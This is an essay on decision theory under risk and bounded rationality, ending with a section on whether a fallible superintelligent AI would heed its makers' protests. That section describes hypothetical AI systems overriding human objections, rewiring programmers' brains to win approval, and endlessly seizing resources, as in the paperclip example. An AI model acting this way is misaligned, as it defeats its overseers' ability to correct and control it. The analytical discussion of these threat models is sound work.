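Maximising the chance of success ignores how bad failure is, and looking only at the worst outcome ignores how likely that outcome is, so both rules seem too crude. Choosing between expected utility theory and Buchak's theory is harder. Buchak's theory allows for the common feeling that a good average does not make up for a serious risk in a single case. But an agent that follows it may sometimes refuse free information, which seems odd when the agent's problem is that it doesn't know enough. Expected utility theory doesn't have this problem, and it can allow for a good deal of caution by assigning very low utilities to disasters.

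### Whether very small risks may be ignored

Nobody can consider every way a plan might fail, so an agent needs some way to decide which risks to ignore. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however good or bad the outcome. According to the forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, he calls this "Nicolausian discounting" after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 to solve the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about gambling.

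In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins £2 if this happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. The expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. So a player who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price to play, although half the time she would win just £2. If she ignored all outcomes with a probability below 1 in 1,000, only the first nine would count, and the game would be worth £9.

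Monton also discusses Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt. Monton objects that people who maximise expected utility in such cases will very probably end up poor for no good reason.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring some risks: evidence is often too coarse to settle how improbable they are. For example, the robot's 10,000 deliveries without catching fire fit a risk of 1 in 100,000 per delivery about as well as a risk of 1 in a billion. This seems right, but it doesn't show that zero is the best figure to use, since an agent that can't tell two small probabilities apart could also use the larger one to be safe.

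A more serious difficulty is that ignored risks add up. Pruss (2022) thinks this long-run effect is the biggest objection to discounting small probabilities. Suppose leaving the robot's tray unstrapped adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of dropping the medicine. A robot that ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 will never take a second to strap it down. Over 200,000 deliveries, it has about an 86% chance of dropping the medicine at least once because the tray was unstrapped.

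A robot that ignores risks below the threshold can miss a large risk even in a single plan. If a delivery could fail from any of 1,000 separate causes, each with a probability of 0.003%, the total risk is about 3%, but each cause is below the threshold. Whether the robot ignores the 3% risk would then depend on how finely somebody had divided the list of causes.

A defender could apply the threshold to the total risk of a policy, such as never using the strap, instead of to each delivery or cause. This helps, but the agent then has to decide which choices belong to the same policy. Pruss suggests trimming extreme values instead of ignoring them. The agent replaces the utility of improbable, extremely good outcomes with an upper limit and that of improbable, extremely bad ones with a lower limit, then calculates expected utility as usual.

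If the upper limit in the St Petersburg game were £1,024, the player would value every larger prize at £1,024, and the game would be worth £11. A fire on the robot would still count against a plan, but only up to the lower limit. Pruss thinks trimming can also answer the objection about the long run. One way would be to trim the total value of a whole series of choices, since a disaster that is likely to happen sooner or later would no longer be an improbable extreme.

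Most plans need no special rule. If a disaster would reduce utility by 5,000 and has a probability of one in a billion, it lowers the expected utility of a delivery by 0.000005. The robot can leave it out because including it would almost never change the choice, even though its probability is not zero. But if the same risk arises in a billion deliveries, or if the loss is a trillion, leaving it out may change the choice. A designer deciding what to ignore should therefore consider the probability, the size of the loss and the number of repetitions together.

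### A paradox for tiny probabilities

The hard cases are those where the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the chance by 0.1%.

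After 693 exchanges you have only about an even chance of surviving, and after 50,000 the chance is less than one in 10²¹, even though each exchange seems well worth it. By making all 50,000, you give up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas use this to show that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

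- **Recklessness:** For any certain gain, however large, an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger gain is better.
- **Timidity:** In some cases, no increase in a gain, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** *A* can be better than *B*, and *B* better than *C*, without *A* being better than *C*.

If a theory is not timid, there is a sequence of gambles in which each is slightly riskier than the one before, but better. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

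Recklessness and timidity are easy to recognise in everyday life. Francis's *Summary* of the paper calls it unreasonably timid to sit at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate a lottery win that hasn't happened yet. The paradox is that a chain of steps that each seem reasonable leads from one kind of mistake to the other.

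On the standard theory, whether an agent is timid or reckless depends on whether the value of outcomes has an upper limit. Suppose *x* more years of life are worth *x*/(*x* + 100), which approaches 1 as *x* grows. The devil's fifth ticket, for 100,000 years, is then the best one. The sixth is worse however many years it offers, because the fifth already offers more than 99.9% of the value that more life could give you, and the sixth lowers your chance of winning by 0.1%. Refusing the sixth is timid, but it doesn't seem foolish in this case.

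Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit less believable for other goods, and especially for harms. Another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less just because many came before it. They also argue that timidity makes choices depend on remote events. If the total value of everything that happens has a limit, the value of a rescue today may depend on how many people lived well in ancient times or live well on distant planets.

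Ignoring small probabilities is also a form of timidity, and it gives little protection from the devil. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million will accept the first 13,808 exchanges, giving up a guaranteed year of life for about a one in a million chance of a longer life. It will refuse the next exchange, however large the offer. With a threshold of 1%, it would stop after 4,602 exchanges, but a robot that ignored every risk below 1% would be dangerous in a hospital.

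Recklessness has its own problems. The St Petersburg game always pays a finite sum, but its expected winnings are infinite, so someone who values it by them would give back any sum she had won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite gain above every certain finite one.

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which they usually call fanaticism. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that denying it is worse, because people who deny it must give up either transitivity or a weak principle about trade-offs, and may make judgements they know they would reject if they learned more. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds Beckstead and Thomas's argument about remote events and a related one by Wilkinson instructive but unpersuasive. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett replies that some arguments for fanaticism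 only cause trouble for implausible versions of the moderate view, and that the rest describe problems that fanatics also have.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) thinks that reasonable people may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, although rationality rules out the most sweeping forms of both fanaticism and its denial. He also argues that in real circumstances even cautious theories must very often rank options by expected value. If so, the designers don't need to settle the paradox before choosing how many times the robot should read the sign, because their options differ by percentage points and no outcome is worth 10^50,000 years of life.

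### Pointing at a target beside a penalty

People choose between risky options even when they point at something, because their hand rarely lands exactly where they aim. In 2003 the psychologists Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy published experiments on how well people allow for this. Participants had to touch a screen quickly. A touch inside a green circle earned 100 points, a touch inside a red circle lost 100 or 500, and both scores counted if the touch landed where the circles overlapped. A touch outside both circles earned nothing.

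*Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) gives the details needed to work out the best place to aim. Each circle had a radius of about 9 mm, and their centres were 1, 1.5 or 2 radii apart. A typical person's touches scattered around her aim point with a standard deviation of about 4 mm in each direction.

Suppose the edge of the red circle passes through the centre of the green one, and the penalty for hitting the red circle is 500 points. Aiming at the centre of the green circle gives a person the best chance of hitting it, 91%, but she will also hit the red circle 41% of the time and lose about 112 points per touch on average. The best aim is nearly 7 mm further from the red circle. She will then hit the green circle only about 60% of the time, but she will hit the red one only about 3% of the time and gain about 44 points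 per touch on average.

Participants shifted their aim as the penalties and distances changed, and earned between 92.0% and 106.9% of the expected earnings for the best aim. Scores above 100% are possible because chance affects how many touches land well. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adults doing a similar task also aimed very close to the best point on average, shifting about 0.97 mm more for each 1 mm increase in the best shift.

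These results suggest that people can make good choices about risk without calculating anything consciously. But a high score doesn't prove that they know how variable their movements are. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person who wrongly believed that her touches were spread evenly over a small disc instead of clustering around the point she aimed at. She would aim less than 1 mm from the best point on average and still earn 97% of the maximum.

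Zhang and colleagues therefore tested people's knowledge more directly. Eighteen participants practiced hitting targets, then saw pairs of shapes and chose the one they thought would be easier to hit. All of them made larger errors vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44, so a tall rectangle was easier to hit than a wide one of the same size. Eight seemed to choose by area alone. Of the other ten, eight chose as if their errors were equally large in both directions.

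People also do worse when the best possible reward is right next to a loss. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2015), in *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal*, asked participants to press a button 2.3 seconds after a signal. In one version, the reward rose steadily to 100 points at the target time, but any later press earned nothing. For someone whose timing varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the best plan is to aim about 0.21 seconds early, which earns 89 points on average. Aiming only 0.1 seconds early would make one press in six too late and earn about 79.

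Participants tended to aim too close to the deadline. One earned 7,296 points in 100 attempts, but would have earned 8,705 by aiming earlier with the same variability. When early and late presses lost points equally, participants' timing was close to the best possible. Pressing a button takes the same effort at any time, so avoidance of tiring movements can't explain the poor results, although it might in some reaching tasks.

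Practice did not solve the problem. In Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016), *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, 15 people did the deadline task 2,250 times. Their timing became less variable over the first four days, and their scores rose. But on the ninth day ten still aimed at the wrong time, some too close to the deadline and others too far from it. Most people who took too much risk at the start still did at the end, even though they saw their score after every attempt.

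So feedback may improve a skill without improving the choice of where to aim. This complicates the encouraging results for bridge players and weather forecasters, who also get regular feedback. A forecaster who says "70%" can check how often it rains after such forecasts, but a participant who presses the button too late can't easily tell whether she chose a bad time or had bad luck. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, a later study, reports that even seeing one's own variability doesn't help.

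People may also have a different aim from the one the researchers assume. Wong, Green and Isaacs (2022) suggest in *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success* that people partly want to succeed on each attempt, regardless of the reward. This could explain some overly cautious timing, but not why some people kept pressing too close to the deadline, since they failed more often and earned less.

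Alternatively, people may use a rule simpler than expected utility that usually gives similar results. Ota and Maloney (2024), in *Dissecting Bayes*, showed participants a scatter of 5 or 30 dots and measured how much each dot affected their decisions about where further dots would fall. The best method uses the whole scatter, but a model in which people relied on a single extreme dot fitted their decisions better.

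## When a limited agent should stop deliberating and when it should revise its plan

An agent that waits until it is certain of success will never act. Suppose the hospital robot enters a room only when its credence that it has the right room reaches 1. Even if it assumes the door sign is correct, ten matching readings raise the odds only to about six trillion to one, not to certainty. So the robot stays in the corridor rereading the sign, and the patient goes without medicine.

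The robot could also keep looking for reasons why its plan might fail. In *OSCAR*, which describes a program that reasons and plans, the philosopher John Pollock (2007) argues that if an agent can express as much about the world as people can, no procedure can always determine whether it has missed an objection to its plan. Listing every relevant probability is no easier, because even a problem with only 300 yes-or-no facts has about 10^90 combinations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

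### Settling for good enough

The American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described a way of choosing that needs far less information. The agent sets an aspiration level, the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes, then examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon later called this satisficing.

His example is a house seller who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Each offer is equally likely to be any price between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller $100.

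| Lowest acceptable offer | Average number of offers | Average sale price | After waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 | $15,000 | $14,900 |
| $15,000 | 2 | $17,500 | $17,300 |
| $18,600 | 7 | $19,300 | $18,590 |
| $19,500 | 20 | $19,750 | $17,750 |
| $19,900 | 100 | $19,950 | $9,950 |

The best minimum price for the seller to accept is about $18,600. Simon shows that this equals what she can expect to get if she refuses an offer and waits for others. A seller who insists on $19,900 does worse than one who takes the first offer, and one who insists on $20,000 has no chance of selling.

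To calculate this price, the seller would have to know how likely each future offer is, and Simon thinks real sellers seldom do. His seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. Simon suggests that aspirations generally rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so the search usually ends.

Some agents look for more options instead of lowering their aspirations. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option led to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the probability of each. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he allowed, and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event.

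Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that a chess player in the middle of a game faces about 10^24 possible sequences of the next sixteen moves. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, he cut the lines of play he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions.

In the strictest form of Simon's method, an agent looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. When every option can fail, none meets this standard, so the agent has to set its aspiration level as a minimum probability of success. The planner BURIDAN satisfices in this sense, stopping when its plan is at least 90% likely to work.

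The method does not specify how high to aim. In the table, aiming too low at $15,000 costs the seller about $1,300, and aiming too high at $19,900 costs her more than $8,600. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian think that Simon's work is useful for describing how agents behave but produced no general account of how limited agents should behave.

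### The price of thinking

A more general approach is to treat thinking as an action that uses time and other resources. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise its expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to deliberation, and called this "type II" rationality. In 1991 Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a rule for single steps of thought, in which the value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's final choice, minus the utility lost by carrying it out. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that the agent should stop deliberating and act when no available computation has a positive value.

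The same rule applies to gathering evidence. With the values used earlier, a correct delivery is worth 100, a failed one is worth −200, and each extra reading of the sign subtracts 1.5. The robot could take a fixed number of readings and go with the majority, or keep reading until one room leads by a set number of readings.

| When the robot stops | Chance of success | Average extra readings | Expected utility |
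|---|---|---|---|
| After one reading | 93.0% | 0 | 79.0 |
| After three readings | 97.2% | 2 | 88.6 |
| After five readings | 97.8% | 4 | 87.4 |
| When one room is two ahead | 97.6% | 1.2 | 91.1 |
| When one room is three ahead | 97.9% | 2.3 | 90.2 |

Going from three readings to five makes success more likely but lowers expected utility, because the extra 0.6 percentage points add 1.8 and the two extra readings subtract 3. The best rule in the table is to stop when one room is two readings ahead. Under this rule, the robot usually stops after two readings and takes more only when they disagree.

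If a failed delivery meant a loss of 5,000, waiting for a lead of three would be better than stopping at a lead of two, with an expected utility of about −11 rather than −23. Higher stakes therefore justify longer but still limited deliberation.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop deliberating too early. Suppose the robot has read the sign once and has to deliver to one of the two rooms. One more reading cannot improve its chance of success. If the two readings agree, the robot goes to the same room as before, and if they disagree, it has no reason to prefer either room and may as well keep its first choice. Since the extra reading also lowers the payoff by 1.5, the robot would deliver at once and miss the benefit of reading until one room leads by two readings. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, explain that this happens because changing one's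 mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that such an agent never deliberates too long, because whenever looking one step ahead favours more thought, so does the best policy.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. For the robot, knowing for certain what is on the sign would add about 14.7 to the expected utility, so it should take no more than about ten extra readings on average.

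This limit applies only to the average. If the readings keep alternating between left and right, neither room gets two ahead and the robot keeps reading, though the probability of this going on forever is 0. The robot should not stop just because it has spent more than the decision was worth. It can't recover what it spent on earlier readings, and if the evidence is balanced again, another reading is worth as much as it was before.

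Some problems also have a firm limit on how much an agent should deliberate. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between a known payoff and an option that yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent initially thinks every success rate is equally likely, and can simulate the option to learn more. If each simulation reduces the agent's net payoff by 0.001, the best policy never runs more than 247 of them.

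### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the best stopping rule took some calculation, which itself takes time. If the robot should first work out whether that calculation is worthwhile, it seems to need a further calculation to decide whether working that out is worthwhile, and so on without end. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in van Hees and Roy's *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (2007), suspected that any formal attempt to treat calculation as an act one decides on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

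One response is to count the time an agent spends deciding how to solve a problem as well as the time it spends solving it. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider how an agent should divide its time between the two. This helps an agent avoid spending more time choosing a method than the choice saves, but working out a good division also takes time.

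A deadline can also stop the regress. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) supposes that time runs out and the agent does whatever looks best at that moment. An agent without a deadline faces what the paper calls "Hamlet's problem". If it finds an argument for acting now, it still has to decide whether to spend time looking for a counter-argument.

Russell and Subramanian propose judging the whole program that an agent runs instead of each decision. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the situations the agent is likely to face. A chess program that always finds the best move may take 10^50 times too long to do so. The bounded-optimal program is the one that scores the most points under tournament rules, including the time limit.

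In their numerical example, an agent has three ways to reach a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, and missing it earns nothing. The slowest method finishes in time 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The middle one finishes half the time and earns 0.25. An agent could also run the fastest method first as a precaution and then the middle one, which earns

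0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the agent knew it had eight seconds, the slowest method would be best.

This approach lets an agent follow a stopping rule without justifying it each time. The robot's designer can work out once that a lead of two is best, and then the robot only has to count. Some mornings it may stop with the wrong answer when a third reading would have corrected it, but that doesn't mean another program would have been better overall.

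The designer's time is limited too, and finding the best program may be much harder than making any of the decisions the robot will face. The designer also has to know which situations are likely. Russell and Subramanian find bounded-optimal programs only for simple agents, such as one that sorts mail by choosing among ready-made methods. Bounded optimality is therefore more useful for comparing programs than for finding them. It spares the robot from deliberating endlessly about how long to deliberate, but the designer still has to settle for a program that is good enough.

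*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests a looser standard for AI systems, under which an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. The paper treats stopping, delegating a task and asking a human supervisor for help as ways of using limited resources in pursuit of a goal. This standard is easier to apply than bounded optimality because nobody has to compare every possible program, but people may disagree about which decisions were reasonable.

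### Calculated shortcuts and simple rules

Psychologists disagree about whether people's mental shortcuts are a good use of limited resources. In a 2020 paper, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend a method called resource-rational analysis. The researcher describes the problem a person has to solve, the mental operations available and how much effort each takes, then works out which strategy best balances accuracy and effort. If people's behaviour does not match that strategy, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem or the mind.

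The best evidence for this approach comes from cases where it predicts how a bias will change. People who start from a guess and adjust it usually stop too close to the guess. If they do this to save time, they should adjust less when the penalty for taking longer is high, and more when the penalty for errors is high. In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied the two penalties separately and found both effects.

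A common objection is that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by assuming suitable mental costs. The 2018 experiments partly avoid this objection because the researchers set the costs themselves. But the button-pressing experiments are harder to explain, because many participants kept aiming to press at the wrong moment even though aiming for a better one would have taken no more effort.

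The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks people often cannot calculate the best use of their resources, because they don't know all the options, outcomes and probabilities. Instead, they use simple rules that work well in particular surroundings. For example, a person using the rule "take the best" to guess which of two cities is larger checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is the national capital. She stops at the first clue that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest.

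In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule on 20 real-world problems against multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression was right 77% of the time on the data used to set its weights, compared with 75% for take the best. On new data, regression was right 68% of the time and take the best 71%, although take the best used only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7. With little data, regression had fitted its weights partly to chance patterns in the sample.

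Investment provides a similar example. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with dividing the money equally. None of the 14 did consistently better on new data. They estimated that, with 25 assets, a standard optimisation method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares.

These results show that more calculation can make a decision worse even when it takes no time or effort, but not that ignoring information is usually best. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take the best is an extreme case of a Bayesian method, in which the starting assumptions about the clues are very strong. The most accurate version of the method usually lay between that extreme and ordinary regression, so it gave some clues little weight without ignoring them.

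The two approaches can also lead to the same choice, since resource-rational analysis may show that a simple rule is best. Which approach is more useful depends on the records a planner has. A hospital that has logged 10,000 deliveries by its robot can estimate the robot's error rates and calculate a stopping rule. Someone starting a new kind of business has no such figures, so a simple rule that has worked in similar cases is probably safer.

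### Plans as tools for limited agents

An agent can also save thought by making a decision early and not reopening it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that this is much of what plans are for. People lack the time and computing power to work out the best action afresh at every moment, so they settle some questions in advance and treat the answers as fixed when they consider other questions.

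Van Hees and Roy summarise the main features of such plans. Someone who intends to go to Paris may next decide to go by train, and then to take the 9:15, without having chosen where to eat. Her plan is partial, and she fills in the details as she needs them. It must also be consistent, so she can't plan to attend a concert in Paris and see a film in Amsterdam on the same evening. The plan is also stable, which means she will not be inclined to reconsider it unless something unexpected happens. This stability allows other people to rely on her, for example by arranging to meet her train.

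Bratman defends sticking to a plan on the grounds that reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements. He is answering the objection that if taking the 9:15 is still the best option, the traveller would choose it again anyway, so her earlier decision seems to add nothing, and if it is no longer the best option, sticking to it seems to be a mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that another train would save her 20 minutes, and it takes ten minutes to find out. Checking would then save her one minute on average, which is less than the ten minutes it takes.

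A limited agent can't calculate whether reconsidering is worthwhile every time she might do it, or she would lose the time her plan was meant to save. Bratman therefore assesses her habits of reconsidering. If they serve her well in general, it can be rational for her to keep her plan without thinking about it, even when reconsidering would have helped. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's idea of judging an agent's program instead of a single choice.

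In *Planning Agents*, Pollock puts more emphasis on being ready to change a plan. He says that plans sometimes fail because the agent believes something false, but much more often because it doesn't know something relevant. Opening a can and putting the food in a bowl will usually feed a cat, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse or the dishwasher has frightened it. Nobody can list every such exception, so planners look for plans that are likely to work and leave the details open. A person walking to the kitchen for coffee does not decide beforehand where to put her feet.

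On Pollock's account, an agent adopts a plan on the assumption that nothing will prevent it from working, and withdraws the plan if it finds a reason against that assumption. The reason may be new evidence, such as a locked door, or a consequence of old beliefs that the agent has just worked out. An agent that keeps track of which beliefs support which steps can repair the affected part without starting again. If the robot learns that the lift is out of order, it needs a new route but can keep its dose calculation.

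Pollock also rejects the demand for the best possible plan, since the agent could always find a better one. The agent should adopt a good plan and replace it if it finds a better one. This is compatible with Bratman's view as long as the agent doesn't spend all its time looking for reasons to change its mind. Neither account gives a figure for how often the agent should look.

### How often to reconsider

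Researchers have studied this question with simulated agents. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a world that changes unpredictably. Researchers can adjust both the robot and its world for experiments. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way for an agent to manage its reasoning would depend largely on its world.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified grid world where holes appeared and later vanished, and the agent scored points by reaching them in time. The world kept changing while the agent planned its route. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured the share of available points each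 agent scored.

All the agents scored less as the world changed faster. Bold agents did better in a slowly changing world, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, since bold ones kept heading for holes that had gone. Longer planning times made boldness more advantageous. Bold agents improved if they also reconsidered after important events, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared.

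A simple calculation shows why the speed of change matters. Suppose the robot's route sometimes becomes blocked, and checking for blockages takes 2 seconds. If it checks every *k* seconds, it discovers a blockage *k*/2 seconds late on average and needs as long again to go back, so it wastes *k* seconds. If blockages occur at a low rate of *q* per second, the time lost per second of travel is about

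2/*k* + *q* × *k*,

which is smallest when *k* is √(2/*q*). With one blockage every 200 seconds on average, the robot should check every 20 seconds, and it loses about 0.2 seconds per second of travel. With one every 20,000 seconds, it should check every 200 seconds and loses only 0.02. If it checked every 20 seconds in the quieter hospital, it would lose about five times as much time as necessary.

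Kinny and Georgeff's agents had only one kind of goal and lost only points when they missed a hole, so their results can't show how often a surgeon or a government should reconsider a plan. The results do show that no single degree of commitment is best everywhere, and that an agent can reduce the harm of sticking to a plan by choosing beforehand which events should make it reconsider.

### Backup plans

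Some goals are worth pursuing although they will probably fail. Suppose a violinist has a 20% chance of winning a place in an orchestra. She values a place at 100, failure with nothing to fall back on at 0, and a safe office job that she could take now at 45. Pursuing only the orchestra is worth 20, so she should take the job. But if she also spends 5 on training as a teacher, and teaching would be worth 40 to her if the orchestra rejects her, pursuing music is worth

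0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 − 5 = 47.

The backup plan makes the ambitious goal a slightly better choice than the office job. Training will take some time from practice, but this is acceptable as long as her chance of a place stays above about 17%.

Like the climber who rarely reaches a summit, she can be fully committed while doubting that she will succeed. Her commitment shows in how much she practises and what she gives up. People often advise someone in her position to believe she will succeed, and optimism may help her keep going after a bad audition. But if she took success for granted, she would have no reason to pay for the training.

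Bratman suggests that people handle such doubts with conditional plans. If he is unsure whether he can move a log from his driveway, he may plan to drive to work if he has moved it and to have a tree company move it if he hasn't. This works for the log, but it treats the violinist's two possibilities too equally. Her plan to teach only requires her to keep that option open, while her plan to join the orchestra requires her to practise now, before she knows whether she will get an audition. So it seems better to say that she unconditionally intends to join the orchestra, and intends to teach if she fails.

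The backup must also be able to succeed when the first plan fails. If half of the violinist's possible failures would come from a hand injury that also prevented her from teaching, the two plans together would be worth only

0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 − 5 = 31,

and she should take the office job. Similarly, the hospital robot's plan to call a nurse if it can't reach a room is of little use if the same power cut disables both the doors and the phones.

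## Whether an agent that knows it is fallible will hold back

Knowing that a plan may fail can make an agent more careful. For example, a violinist who knows that her performing career may fail might also train as a teacher. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that the same knowledge would stop a very capable machine from carrying out a disastrous plan over its makers' protests. Others think it could make such a machine more dangerous.

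### Loosemore's argument

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) responds to stories about machines too intelligent for anyone to stop. In one, a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. In another, by Yudkowsky, a machine learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

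Loosemore argues that any machine this intelligent would know five things about itself:

- Some of its abstract concepts do not clearly pick out anything in the world.
- New information can overturn what it believes.
- The probabilities it uses are subject to unavoidable errors.
- Engineers may update its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects on its conclusions.
- It has to cut searches short, and its conclusions can depend on where it stops.

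Loosemore then imagines the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning can go badly wrong and that the drip is an example. He thinks the story works only if the machine answers "I don't care." He calls the assumption behind this answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, a machine that has reached a conclusion cannot consider that its reasoning may be wrong, whatever the evidence. Loosemore thinks no machine could coherently follow the doctrine while knowing the five facts. He expects the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that many weak considerations shape each decision, as he believes they do in people.

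The argument has four steps:

1. The machine knows that its reasoning may be wrong.
2. Its makers' protests are strong evidence that its reasoning is wrong this time.
3. So it should doubt that the plan will achieve its goal.
4. So it will drop the plan or redesign itself.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about goals

The first step is hard to deny, but it applies equally to every plan the machine could choose, including doing nothing. The argument therefore depends on the protests, and how much they matter depends on the machine's goal.

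Suppose the machine's goal is to give people the lives they want, and it is 95% confident that the drip will do so. If people are 50 times more likely to protest when the plan would fail than when it would succeed, hearing protests lowers the odds of success from 19:1 to 19:50, and the machine's confidence falls to about 28%. If its goal were instead to raise the level of dopamine in people's brains, people would protest just as much whether or not the drip raised it, so the machine should stay 95% confident.

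Loosemore's critics separate doubt about facts from doubt about goals. When people protest, a machine can learn that its makers regret the goal they gave it and still have no reason to pursue a different one. Similarly, someone who learns that natural selection favoured her desires because they led to more descendants does not usually decide to have as many children as possible.

Critics point out that an agent can accept that it will make mistakes and still judge acting better than not acting, as the hospital robot does when it delivers medicine with a 7% risk of failure. With the values used for that delivery, the robot should wait if its chance of success is below 50%, so it would not go ahead if that chance fell to 28%. But if a failed plan were no worse for the agent's goal than doing nothing, any chance of success would be enough reason to act.

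The prediction that the machine would redesign itself has the same weakness. A machine that compares designs by how well they raise dopamine will reject one that gives weight to protests, because that design would put fewer people on the drip. It would still correct its factual mistakes, such as a wrong dose, but this would only make the plan more effective.

Loosemore replied in online discussions that critics had misunderstood what he was criticizing. He meant a machine built to carry out its plan despite having overwhelming evidence that the plan does not fit the goal meant to justify it. In his example, a gardening machine is sent to pick strawberries, and its planner concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The machine knows that this will produce charcoal and can hear the kitchen staff objecting, so to continue it has to act as if its planner were always right. Loosemore added that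 a machine with this flaw would have made so many absurd mistakes during development that it could never have become powerful.

The strawberry example is convincing because charcoal fails the goal by any standard, and a machine that missed this would be bad at gardening. The drip is different if the machine's makers defined its goal as a certain brain chemistry, because the plan then achieves the goal. Such a machine could learn facts and plan very well throughout its development, and its makers might notice the problem only when it became able to do something they hated.

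The dispute is largely about design. If a machine interprets "happiness" with the same concepts it uses to understand people, what it learns about people can correct its plans. If its makers fix the definition separately, further learning may never affect it. One critic compares this to a bug in a machine's built-in arithmetic. The machine cannot find the bug by checking its sums, because the same bug affects the checks, and knowing that such errors are possible does not tell it where they are.

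An obvious remedy is a separate program that compares each plan with what the programmers intended. Yudkowsky thinks this is a good idea but warns that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore objects that a machine required to ask before acting should have asked before the rewiring. He is right if the machine must ask before every action, but if it only needs the programmers' approval in the end, it could get that approval by rewiring them.

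Loosemore gives good reasons to build machines that treat objections as evidence about what they should do. But he goes too far in calling the disaster stories logically incoherent, because a machine can doubt all its beliefs about the world and still have a goal that gives it no reason to listen to objections.

### The agent that is never sure it has finished

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent may keep acting because it knows it is fallible. Suppose someone tells a machine to make exactly one million paperclips, hoping that a limited goal will keep it from using too many resources. The machine may never completely rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips or has false memories of making them. It may therefore always expect to do better by checking again than by stopping, and so keep building equipment to check with. *Superintelligence 12*,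 a reading-group summary of a chapter of the book, gives a version with ten paperclips.

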